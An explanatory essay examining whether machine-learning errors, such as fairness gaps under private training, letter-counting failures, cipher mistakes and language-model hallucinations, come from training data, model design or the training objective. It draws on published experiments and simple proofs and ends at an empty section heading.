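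Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured the consequences on handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone, so a batch of 256 images held only two or three 8s. Ordinary training reached 97 per cent accuracy on 8s and 99 per cent on 2s, while private training reached 77 per cent on 8s and 98 per cent on 2s. With clipping but no noise, accuracy on 8s was 93 per cent, so most of the loss appeared only when they added noise as well.

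These four results show why it can be hard to name one cause. Scarcity alone left accuracy on the 8s two percentage points below accuracy on the 2s. Private training alone lowered accuracy on the 2s by one point. Together, scarcity and private training lowered accuracy on the 8s by about 20 points. Someone comparing the two training methods would blame the design, and someone comparing the two digits under private training would blame the data. Hooker's view that harm is a product of both data and design fits this experiment better than either explanation alone.

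Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in more realistic tasks. Private training reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces when a network classified gender, and for tweets in African-American English when it classified sentiment. But group size was not the only factor, since the private network did well on reptiles even though they were fairly rare in a collection of wildlife photographs.

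Later results also vary. In one experiment in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), differentially private training lowered accuracy by 0.07 on well-represented classes and by 0.68 on the under-represented one. On two other datasets, Adult and Dutch, the minority did not always lose more. In one comparison, men lost more accuracy, although the non-private model was less accurate for women.

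Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, started from large pretrained networks and used private training only in the last stage. Their private medical classifiers had no larger gaps between demographic groups than non-private ones. A better training method can therefore avoid the harm, as Hooker would expect, but this one also relies on a great deal of additional data. Pretraining cannot fully explain the result, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also pretrained their face network and still found a gap.

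### Searching for a fairer face recogniser

Pruning and private training both restrict a network whose architecture has already been chosen. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) studied the choice of architecture itself. They trained 29 architectures to recognise when photographs showed the same person, using two face datasets, CelebA and VGGFace2, balanced between men and women. They also varied the optimiser, learning rate and loss function, for a total of 355 training runs.

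Their measure of unfairness starts from a photograph's rank, the number of pictures of other people that the network places closer to it than a picture of the same person. A rank of zero is a correct match. The rank disparity is then

| average rank for men − average rank for women |.

Architectures differed considerably in rank disparity, and accuracy predicted it poorly. Among the reasonably accurate networks, the correlation between error and disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2. Two networks can make the same number of mistakes but distribute them differently, which may be how design can matter here even though architecture made so little difference to the average losses of language models.

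Dooley and colleagues then took the most accurate architecture, the Dual Path Network, and automatically searched over 729 versions of its basic building block, along with the training settings. The networks this search found had error rates of 3 to 4 per cent on CelebA test photographs. No standard network with an error rate below 10 per cent matched them on both accuracy and disparity.

This is some of the best evidence for the design side, because the photographs stayed the same. But Dooley and colleagues conclude that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves", which goes further than the experiment supports. The experiment shows that architecture changes the size of the gap, but not how large the gap would be with other photographs. The search also varied the loss function, which is part of the training objective. Some architectures gave very different disparities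 when the team retrained them from new random starting points, so chance may explain part of the spread. The architectures with the best trade-offs were also not all the same for the two collections.

Later studies of related tasks have also found that design affects fairness, but they do not agree on which designs are fairer. *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset* (2024) reports a similar search on images of skin lesions, using the same data processing and training method for every network. The best architecture had an unfairness score about 66 per cent lower than that of MobileNetV2, a standard small network. Changing the training method while keeping the architecture fixed also lowered the score, by 11 to 50 per cent.

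Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems*, tested models that predict a person's gender from a photograph. When they added shortcut connections between the layers of a small network and trained it on the same pictures, accuracy rose for women and fell for men. Because the training pictures were the same, this change can be attributed to the architecture. But the same model could appear biased against women on one test collection and against men on another, although both collections had equal numbers of each. A gap measured on one set of faces is therefore weak evidence of which architecture is fairer in general.

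In another comparison, the models differed in pretraining data as well as architecture. *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) concerns systems that detect attempts to fool a face scanner, for example with a printed photograph. A pretrained transformer was more accurate than older methods and treated ethnic groups more evenly. A smaller transformer without pretraining had an error rate 3.3 times as high for one ethnic group as for another. The study concludes that architecture and pretraining data probably produced the improvement together.

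As with pruning, the result depends on the measure used. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) found that larger networks were more accurate on average and that their accuracy varied less between groups. But with ArcFace, a standard training method for face recognition, the larger network had wider gaps between groups in false matches and missed matches.

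### An error that no data can remove

Different data might also have narrowed the gap in all these experiments. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, involving trigram models, in which no data could help. These language models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two words before it.

Suppose the model has to complete two sentences, each of which comes up half the time. One is "She lost it and was completely out of ...", and the other is the same except that it begins with "He".

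The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". But when the model chooses between "her" and "his", the only words it can see are "out of", which are the same in both sentences. It must therefore give "her mind" the same probability, a, in both cases, and likewise give "his mind" the same probability, b. Since a and b cannot add up to more than 1,

error rate = ½(1 − a) + ½(1 − b) = 1 − (a + b)/2 ≥ ½.

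A model that writes "her mind" 70 per cent of the time is wrong in 30 per cent of the sentences about women and 70 per cent of those about men, an average error rate of 50 per cent. Any other split between "her" and "his" gives the same average.

Kalai and colleagues derive this from a more general theorem, which links the errors a model makes in writing to the errors it would make as a judge of given answers. They turn a model into a judge by accepting any answer to which it gives a probability above a chosen threshold. They test the judge on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Here the test has four equally likely pairs of sentence and ending, since either ending can follow either sentence. The trigram judge has to treat "her mind" the same way after both sentences, so it is right about one and wrong about the other. The same is true of "his mind", so the judge is wrong half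 the time whatever the threshold.

The remaining step connects judging to writing. Imagine choosing the threshold at random between 0 and 1. The chance that the judge accepts an answer is then exactly the probability that the model would write it. If the model writes the wrong ending with probability e, the judge accepts a wrong ending with average probability e and rejects a right one with average probability e. Its average misjudgement rate is therefore e as well. We already know that this rate is a half, so e is a half. For questions with C possible answers, the general result is

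error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt,

where opt is the lowest misjudgement rate that any model of that type can achieve. With C = 2 and opt = ½, the bound is again ½.

The proof shows that the trigram model would fail even if its training text were unlimited and free of mistakes. Even the ideal predictor is wrong half the time if it sees only "out of", so the error is irreducible for those inputs. The developers chose the inputs when they designed the model, which makes this a very strong case for blaming the design.

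The data still affect how large the error is. The figure of one half applies when the two sentences are equally common. If nine in ten sentences were about women, a model that always wrote "her mind" would be wrong only one time in ten.

A window long enough to include "She", which is eight words before the gap, would create too many possible contexts. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 100 million possible two-word contexts and 10^32 possible eight-word ones. A model that keeps separate counts for each context could never be trained on enough text to fill them in, so a poor design can look like a shortage of data in practice.

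The proof does not apply to modern language models, which read thousands of words at once. According to Kalai and colleagues, a model can be poor because its design cannot represent the right answer, as with the trigram model, or because training produced a bad fit despite an adequate design.

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, may have found an example of the second. They trained OPT, a transformer designed by Meta, on 100 million words and tested it on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. In 24 of them, the model came to favour the ungrammatical sentences early in training, and in nearly all of those it still did at the end. One contrast pairs "Patrick is irritating to talk to" with the faulty "Patrick is about to talk to". In a large collection of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does. A model based only on which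 words tend to follow each other would therefore favour the faulty sentence.

Manna and colleagues suggest that transformers first learn such word pairs and can then get stuck with the preferences they produce. They judged that this explanation fitted 12 of the 14 failures suitable for testing it, and all 30 testable contrasts that the model got right from early on. They made these judgements by inspection and planned to check them by building a word-pair model. If they are right, training data and model design each explain part of the failures. The misleading frequencies are in the text, while the tendency to learn word pairs first is an inductive bias that comes from the network and the way it is trained.

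### Counting letters

Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the letters in a word. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from China, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. It answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7.

One possible cause is tokenization, which counts as model design because it is part of the input encoding. A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters, and each token is represented by a number from a fixed list. DEEPSEEK becomes the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The number for EEP doesn't show that the token has two Es and no D. The model can learn this only from its training, for instance from text in which people spell words out.

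DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, counts letters reliably. When asked the same question, it spelled out the word, checked each letter and arrived at 1. Kalai and colleagues infer that V3 failed because it was a poor model, "assuming similar training data".

The argument depends mostly on that assumption, which is doubtful. DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3's base model further, with worked examples and rewards for correct answers. The two models share an architecture and a tokenizer but differ in the data and rewards of their later training, so comparing them cannot show that V3's design was at fault. Kalai and colleagues can still call V3 the poorer model, because they use the phrase for a bad fit as well as a bad design.

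R1's success also shows that tokenization does not make the task impossible. The tokens D, EEP, SEE and K determine every letter of the word, so a model that has learned how each token is spelled can write the letters out separately and count them, as R1 does. The trigram model, by contrast, receives identical input for two sentences that need different answers, so its input lacks the information it needs.

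Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that distribution shift may contribute, since a question about the Ds in DEEPSEEK may be unlike most training text. They think it matters less than the quality of the model, because reasoning models such as R1 get the answer right. But R1's extra training may have included practice at step-by-step checking, in which case training data could also explain its success. Model design is still a plausible reason that counting letters is hard, since the models read tokens rather than single letters. A fairer test would train two models on the same text, one reading tokens and the other reading single letters.

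### Learning a rule or learning its examples

An older argument for blaming design comes from cognitive science. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", a property they called systematicity. A system that builds sentences out of symbols has this property automatically, because it handles both sentences with the same parts and the same rule. Nothing in a neural network guarantees it, and language models sometimes fail in ways that resemble a lack of systematicity. In the reversal curse, for example, a model trained on "A is B" cannot infer that B is A. If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, such errors come from the architecture.

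Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni replied in *Nature* in 2023 with a new training recipe for a standard transformer. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) describes the recipe. Each training item is a miniature language of seven invented words, four that name coloured discs and three that are instructions. If "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "repeat three times", then "fep blicket" means three red discs. The transformer reads a few translated examples and a new phrase as one string, and has to translate the phrase. One colour word appears only by itself in the examples, so the model has to combine it with the instructions for the first time.

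Lake and Baroni changed the training data for an ordinary architecture and reported that their best model was perfectly systematic. This result favours data as the explanation, because an error long attributed to the architecture seemed to disappear when the data changed.

Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 new phrases in the kind of language that Lake and Baroni had used in their evaluation, and tested the same model on each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The model was always right on 51 of the phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one phrase, its accuracy ranged from 16 per cent when it had to use yellow in a new way to 62 per cent when the colour was green.

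They then looked at rules outside the range of the training items, which all produced between two and eight discs. The model could learn from its examples to repeat a disc any number of times from two to eight, though less well for the higher numbers, which were rarer in training. It could not learn to repeat a disc nine times or to leave it as a single disc. It failed outside the training range even when it only had to copy the answer from the examples.

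Small changes to the training also made the model generalise poorly. When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained it with all rule lengths from two to eight equally common, it struggled to generalise at all. When they left out rules of length four, it could not reliably apply them, even though it had been trained on shorter and longer rules.

Much of this would be expected if the training data caused the errors, since the model succeeds roughly where it had many training items. The result for length four, which was missing from the training data, is better evidence for the design explanation, because a learner with a different inductive bias could have filled the gap from the neighbouring cases. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that people would do so easily, but they did not test any. They also did not train another architecture on the same items, which could have shown whether the transformer's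 design caused the failure.

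## The case that the training objective explains them

A model trained on accurate data, with an architecture that can represent every right answer, can still make the same kind of mistake repeatedly because training rewarded something other than being right. One example is the medical risk score that predicted spending when doctors wanted to know how much care patients needed. The main example in recent work is hallucination, the tendency of language models to state plausible falsehoods confidently.

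Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. False statements in the training text can cause errors, as the misconceptions in TruthfulQA did, but the web is unlikely to contain three different wrong birthdays for one computer scientist. Kalai and colleagues argue that models would hallucinate even if all their training text were true. They say pretraining produces the false statements, and the way developers grade models afterwards helps to keep them.

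### Judging an answer and writing one

A language model can avoid ever stating a falsehood by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by only reciting documents from an accurate training set. But pretraining trains a model to give every possible text the probability with which it occurs in the training distribution. A model that did this perfectly would state no falsehoods if the training text were accurate, but learning the distribution exactly would take far too much text. The proof therefore concerns models that have learned from a finite sample.

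Any model that writes can also serve as a judge, if we accept the texts it finds probable and reject the rest. The trigram proof used this idea for questions with two possible endings, and the general version allows for a great many wrong answers. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the much larger set of plausible but false ones, with |V| and |E| their sizes. Half of the judge's test consists of valid texts, as frequent as they are in the training distribution. The other half consists of false texts, all equally likely. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

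error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that does. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual pretraining loss pushes δ towards zero.

The factor of two appears in both kinds of error the judge can make. If the judge accepts a false text, that text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the judge rejects valid texts that account for 10 per cent of the training distribution, those texts make up 5 per cent of the test. A calibrated model also puts about 10 per cent of its output below the threshold. Very little of that output can be valid, because each valid text there has a probability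 of at most 1/|E| and there are few valid texts compared with false ones. Almost 10 per cent of the model's output must therefore be false, which is about twice the judge's 5 per cent error on the test.

Birthdays show how tight the bound can be. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday and only the 365 dates are allowed as answers, a model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. Every date then falls just below the threshold of 1/364, so δ is zero. The judge rejects them all, including the right one, and is wrong on half its test. The bound is therefore 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.73 per cent, which matches the model's actual error rate of 364/365 to two decimal places.

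Spelling is different, because it follows patterns that a model can learn. A good judge can tell "Greetings" from "Greatings", so the bound allows for a model that rarely misspells words. This fits the behavior of chatbots, which seldom make spelling mistakes but do invent dates.

### Facts that appear once

To turn this into a prediction, Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will face a question whose answer was not in its training data. They base the estimate on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered in no other example.

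Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 20 per cent. Alan Turing devised an estimator that uses this rate as the chance that the next statement will concern somebody new. This works because a statement removed at random from the 1,000 and treated as the next to arrive would concern somebody new only if it was a singleton, which happens one time in five. So about a fifth of further birthday questions from the same population would concern people whose birthdays were not in the training text, and the model's guesses for them would nearly always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts.

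The exact theorem subtracts something for chance. With N training examples and at least |E| wrong answers to each question, it holds with 99 per cent probability that

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For a singleton rate of 20 per cent and 364 wrong dates, the error rate with 100 million examples must be at least 18 per cent minus δ. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum is less than 8 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate roughly as low as the singleton rate, so with 100 million examples the best such model would have an error rate between about 18 and 20 per cent.

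The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, where knowing the answer to one question doesn't help with another. It is also uninformative about facts that appear many times in training text, such as most countries' capitals, which models rarely get wrong. References to books and articles are harder for the theory to explain. Authors publicise their work on web pages, in CVs and in journals, so the singleton rate for references should be low, yet chatbots often invent them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, acknowledge this and suggest that a poor model could be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their explanation for one of the best-known kinds of hallucination therefore relies on model design.

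An earlier bound by Kalai and Santosh Vempala did not cover questions or admissions of ignorance. *Innovation* (2026), by other researchers, shows that one version of this bound becomes uninformative once the training set is too large relative to the number of unseen statements, and derives further lower bounds to complement it.

### Is this just a shortage of data?

One could reasonably say that the theorem describes a gap in the data, because a fact that appears only once appears too rarely. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, provide good evidence for this reading. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often the facts repeated and kept the training method fixed. As the share of once-seen facts rose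 from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false statements in the models' output rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The bound allows the share of false statements to be lower than the singleton rate here because miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns conclude that the composition of the training data is "a primary lever" for controlling hallucination.

Kalai and colleagues accept that any training set will have gaps, but argue that a model can lack a fact without stating a false one. They imagine a system that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It could have the same gaps in its knowledge as a language model, yet it would never hallucinate. Their bound implies that such a system must be badly calibrated as a model of text. People who write about an obscure person's birthday usually know the date, and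 a model that has learned to imitate them will supply a date too.

Missing data therefore explain why the model lacks the date, but not why it gives one anyway. According to Kalai and colleagues, adding admissions of ignorance to the training text would not be enough to stop it. Their theorem already covers text with many such admissions, since only stated facts count towards the singleton rate.

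A further experiment by Miao and Kearns makes the two explanations harder to separate. They trained small pretrained language models further on 10,000 invented biographies, and in the last stage repeated 5 per cent of them ten times. When about 28 per cent of the biographies appeared once, hallucination in T5-Small fell by roughly 40 per cent, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same.

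Repeating examples changes the data, but Miao and Kearns did it to worsen the model's calibration. They think the model becomes overconfident about the repeated facts and so less often generates facts it has barely learned. Because training lowers a sum of losses, repeating an example ten times has the same effect as multiplying its loss by ten, which changes the objective. The remedy was also unreliable. With two GPT-2 models, repetition in the last stage increased hallucination, and only repetition in the first stage reduced it, by 8 to 10 per cent.

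Removing once-seen facts may also reduce a model's capacity for discovery. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) note that Kalai and Vempala's theory assumes every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which leaves a model almost no chance of discovering anything. Uzunoglu and colleagues instead assume that some unseen statements are plausible, each with a probability between α and β of being true. Among such statements made by a model, the expected ratio of true to false ones lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If each is as likely to be true as false, the model makes one discovery per hallucination on average.

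Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained language models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, varying the share of examples that appeared only once in the training data. Models trained with a larger share of these examples correctly predicted more results that were too recent for them to have seen. If this holds generally, facts that appear only once may look like a defect in the data, but they also help a model produce new, correct statements.

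### Why grading rewards a guess

Post-training is meant to correct errors that remain after pretraining, and it has reduced hallucination considerably. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining hallucination to how models are graded. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

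They propose to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and to tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for giving it, and zero for abstaining. The expected score is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, and with t = 0.9 it costs 9.

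| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −8.97 |
| 30 per cent | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 60 per cent | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95 per cent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, a model should answer even when it is picking a birthday at random. A model that is 60 per cent sure should answer when the confidence threshold t is 0.5 and abstain when t is 0.9.

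Real scores show the same incentive. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first even though it is less reliable.

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on four leading models from late 2025. The model answers a question twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, calculated from the researchers' reported scores.

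| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed about two-thirds of three models' wrong answers and a third of Claude Opus 4.5's. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would not use it.

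When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring in each question, the check improved all four models' scores, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 0, 1, 3 or 9 points. The improvement at zero came from a different remedy, because abstaining cannot help when wrong answers carry no penalty. In that condition, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers.

Without the check, all four models scored below zero when they lost 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, so they would have done better by never answering. Stating the penalty was not enough to stop them guessing. Earlier training may have taught them to guess, as Kalai and colleagues would expect, but the models may also have overestimated their chances of being right, in which case they would have guessed too often under any scoring.

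A test score is not a training objective, and in a summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They argue that developers use the scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so the development process as a whole optimises for high scores. This is plausible, but the experiment with the four models does not test it, because it only shows which kind of grading would favour a remedy. A direct test would post-train two copies of one model, penalising wrong answers in only one of them, and compare how often each hallucinates.

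### Embers of autoregression

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) extends the case against the objective from facts such as birthdays, which a model either has or has not seen, to tasks such as sorting a list, where anyone who follows the rule will get the right answer. Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it. The paper argues that a model trained this way will keep some of the tendencies of a text predictor whatever people use it for. It predicts that the model will do worse on tasks that are rare in Internet text, and worse when the right answer is an improbable piece of text.

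In one test, McCoy and colleagues used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in the most common one, rot-13, which shifts letters by 13 places and which people use in online forums to hide spoilers. The decoding rule is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 got 51 per cent right when the message was an ordinary sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and only 13 per cent right when it was a jumble, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

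Their explanation uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate message fits the cipher text, and the second is how common the message is in general. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every message but one, so the second makes no difference. A model's estimate of the fit is imperfect, so the first factor is above zero for several candidates, and the more common ones have an advantage.

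In an example from *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 was given an enciphered sentence saying that some names "were chanted for security reasons", but it wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose its reading of the cipher favoured "chanted" by ten to one, but the probability it gave each sentence as English favoured "changed" by a hundred to one. Together these would favour "changed" by ten to one.

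GPT-4 also did worse on a rare task than on similar common ones. It decoded 82 per cent of messages in a cipher with a shift of one and 76 per cent with a shift of three, but 2 per cent with a shift of two. Shifts of one and three are common online, three because Julius Caesar used it, while a shift of two is rare. Difficulty cannot explain the gap, since shifting by two is no harder than shifting by three.

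McCoy and colleagues counted 95,942 mentions of alphabetical order and 629 of reverse alphabetical order in a large collection of web text. GPT-4 sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly in alphabetical order and 32 per cent in reverse. Numbers provide a control, because ascending and descending order are about equally common for them. GPT-4 sorted 82 per cent of number lists correctly in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order, so it had no general trouble with sorting backwards.

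They also considered whether tokenization, part of the model's design, explains the miscounted letters. GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9 per cent of 1,000 words that are each a single token, so it could identify their letters. It remains unexplained why GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three than with rot-13, which is by far the most common shift in the web text they examined. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents.

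### The same tests on a reasoning model

GPT-4 is several generations old, and reasoning models work through such tasks in steps. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The drop in accuracy on rare tasks had mostly disappeared. GPT-4 formed 76 per cent of acronyms correctly from the first letters of words and 3 per cent from the second letters. o1 scored 100 per cent with first letters and 99.9 per cent with second letters.

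The penalty returned on harder items. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 sorted them into alphabetical order much more reliably than into reverse order. It also used far more tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, although it was almost equally accurate on both. The probability of the answer still had a large effect on accuracy. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable.

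That version of o1 is more than two years old, and nobody seems to have published the same tests on a newer reasoning model. Current models would probably get nearly all the original items right, and a model that can run a short program can decode any shift cipher. A fair repeat would need items hard enough that today's models still make mistakes.

### Next-word prediction or Internet text?

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes these errors as reflecting the objective that developers optimised the models for. McCoy and colleagues' own account is broader, because they define the problem a language model has to solve as next-word prediction, on Internet text, with a neural network, which includes the data and architecture too. In the 2024 journal version, they add that next-word prediction is not the only objective likely to have these effects. Any system that models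 text would probably favour high-probability text, and any that learns statistically would probably do better on common tasks.

By that reasoning, the two effects have different causes. The trouble with rare tasks seems to come mainly from the training data. People seldom encode messages by shifting each letter two places, and if they did so as often as they use rot-13, GPT-4 would probably have learned to decode them.

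The preference for probable answers is harder to attribute to the data. In any collection of real writing, some sentences are far more common than others, and a model must learn which ones to predict text well. This knowledge causes errors only when people use the model for something else, such as decoding a cipher, and only if the model reads the cipher unreliably. More training on ciphers or a better architecture could therefore also reduce the error.

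The results from o1 do not settle the question. Most of the penalty for rare tasks disappeared after OpenAI added an objective that rewarded the model for solving reasoning problems, but the extra training also gave the model new problems to practise on, so the improvement could have come from either the objective or the data. OpenAI has not published the details of that training. A cleaner experiment would train models on the same text with different objectives and then test them on the ciphers. Researchers have made this kind of comparison for images, by training models on the same ImageNet photographs with either captions or category labels, and the change of objective made little difference to robustness.

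## Does the error also appear on fresh data of the training kind?

Faulty data, a poor design and a badly chosen objective can all produce the same error rate when a model is in use. Developers can narrow down the cause by also testing the model on held-out data. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide for engineers, Ng (2018) explains how to interpret the results.

Ng's example is a phone app that finds pictures of cats. The developers train a network mostly on photographs from websites, but users upload phone pictures, which are blurrier and worse lit. Suppose the network gets 1 per cent of its training photographs wrong and 10 per cent of the users' pictures. The users' pictures are both new to the network and of a different kind, so either difference could explain the extra errors. Photographs held out from the training collection can separate the two explanations, because they are new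 but of the same kind. If the network gets 1.5 per cent of those wrong, novelty accounts for half a percentage point of the increase and the change in the kind of picture accounts for the other 8.5. Ng calls the second problem data mismatch.

The table gives four of Ng's patterns, with errors in per cent.

| Training | Held-out | Deployment | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 10 | Data mismatch |
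| 1 | 5 | 5 | Weak on new examples, even of the training kind |
| 10 | 11 | 12 | Weak even on the training examples |
| 10 | 11 | 20 | Weak even on the training examples, plus data mismatch |

People recognise cats almost perfectly, so Ng treats nearly all of a 10 per cent training error as avoidable. A network with errors of 10 per cent on its training photographs, 11 per cent on fresh photographs of the same kind and 20 per cent on phone pictures therefore has two faults. It does poorly even on the photographs it learned from, which usually means that its design or training needs work, and its error is 9 points higher on phone pictures than on fresh photographs of the training kind. Collecting more phone pictures might remove those 9 points but would probably leave much of the remaining error.

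A model can score well on held-out data even when the training data or the objective is at fault. This test would not have detected the X-ray labeller's missed negations or the American risk score's wrong target. A mismatch between training and deployment data does not prove that the data are at fault either. A pneumonia model that relies on the metal marker will do badly at a new hospital, but another model might have fitted the same images by using the lungs. To identify the cause, we need to know how badly a perfect learner would have done with the same training distribution.

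### What the ideal predictor would lose too

The perfect learner here is the ideal predictor for the training distribution. Call it f*, and call the actual model f. Let g* be the ideal predictor for the deployment distribution, and let R be the error rate in deployment. The model's excess error, meaning its error beyond the lowest possible, then splits into two parts:

R(f) − R(g*) = [R(f*) − R(g*)] + [R(f) − R(f*)].

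The part in the first bracket comes from the difference between the two distributions, since even a perfect learner would have it. This particular model adds the part in the second bracket.

Suppose New York hospitals label 70 per cent of a certain kind of X-ray as pneumonia, while Indiana hospitals, which use a stricter standard, label only 20 per cent that way. The best rule for New York is to call every such X-ray pneumonia. In Indiana that rule is wrong 80 per cent of the time, while calling them all normal is wrong 20 per cent of the time. No architecture could have learned the Indiana standard from New York labels, so the training data account for the whole 60-point difference. If a model learned the New York rule exactly, its design would add no further error.

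The model's part of the error can have many sources, including its architecture, optimisation method and objective. It can also come from too few examples, because f* is ideal for the whole training distribution, while a real model is trained on only a sample. More data of the same kind may therefore also reduce this part of the error.

In the New York example, the right answer for a given X-ray changed. Under a pure input shift it does not, and the first bracket is then zero wherever the training distribution covers the inputs. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed this situation in 2000, and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof for models that output probabilities. Let p*(y|x) be the true probability of answer y for input x, and p(y|x) the model's. Averaged over the answers that occur with x,

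E[log p*(y|x)] − E[log p(y|x)] = D(p*‖p) ≥ 0.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is never negative. So no forecast can beat the true probabilities on any input, and changing how often each input occurs cannot make another forecast beat them overall.

Of the 100 patients with identical X-rays, 30 have pneumonia. A forecast of 0.3 has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.61 on these patients, and a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. If such patients become ten times as common, the average loss over all patients may rise because these cases are hard to predict, but 0.3 is still the best forecast for each of them.

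Real models are seldom ideal, so input shifts do hurt them. For example, the straight line that best fits a curve where most of the training inputs lie may be far off elsewhere, even though the curve has not changed. A model flexible enough to follow the curve, trained on enough examples along its length, would avoid these errors. So if a pure input shift causes avoidable errors on inputs that the training distribution covers, the shift has exposed a weakness that the model already had.

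The split is undefined for inputs outside the training distribution. Suppose that 30 per cent of the deployment inputs are cartoons and the training distribution has none. Two predictors can both be ideal for the training distribution even if one gets every cartoon right and the other gets every cartoon wrong, yet their deployment error rates differ by 30 percentage points. The ideal predictor therefore has no single deployment error rate. The model's answers for cartoons depend on its inductive bias, but only because the training data didn't determine them, so the errors can reasonably be blamed on either the data or the design.

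### A change in the mix and a change in the answers

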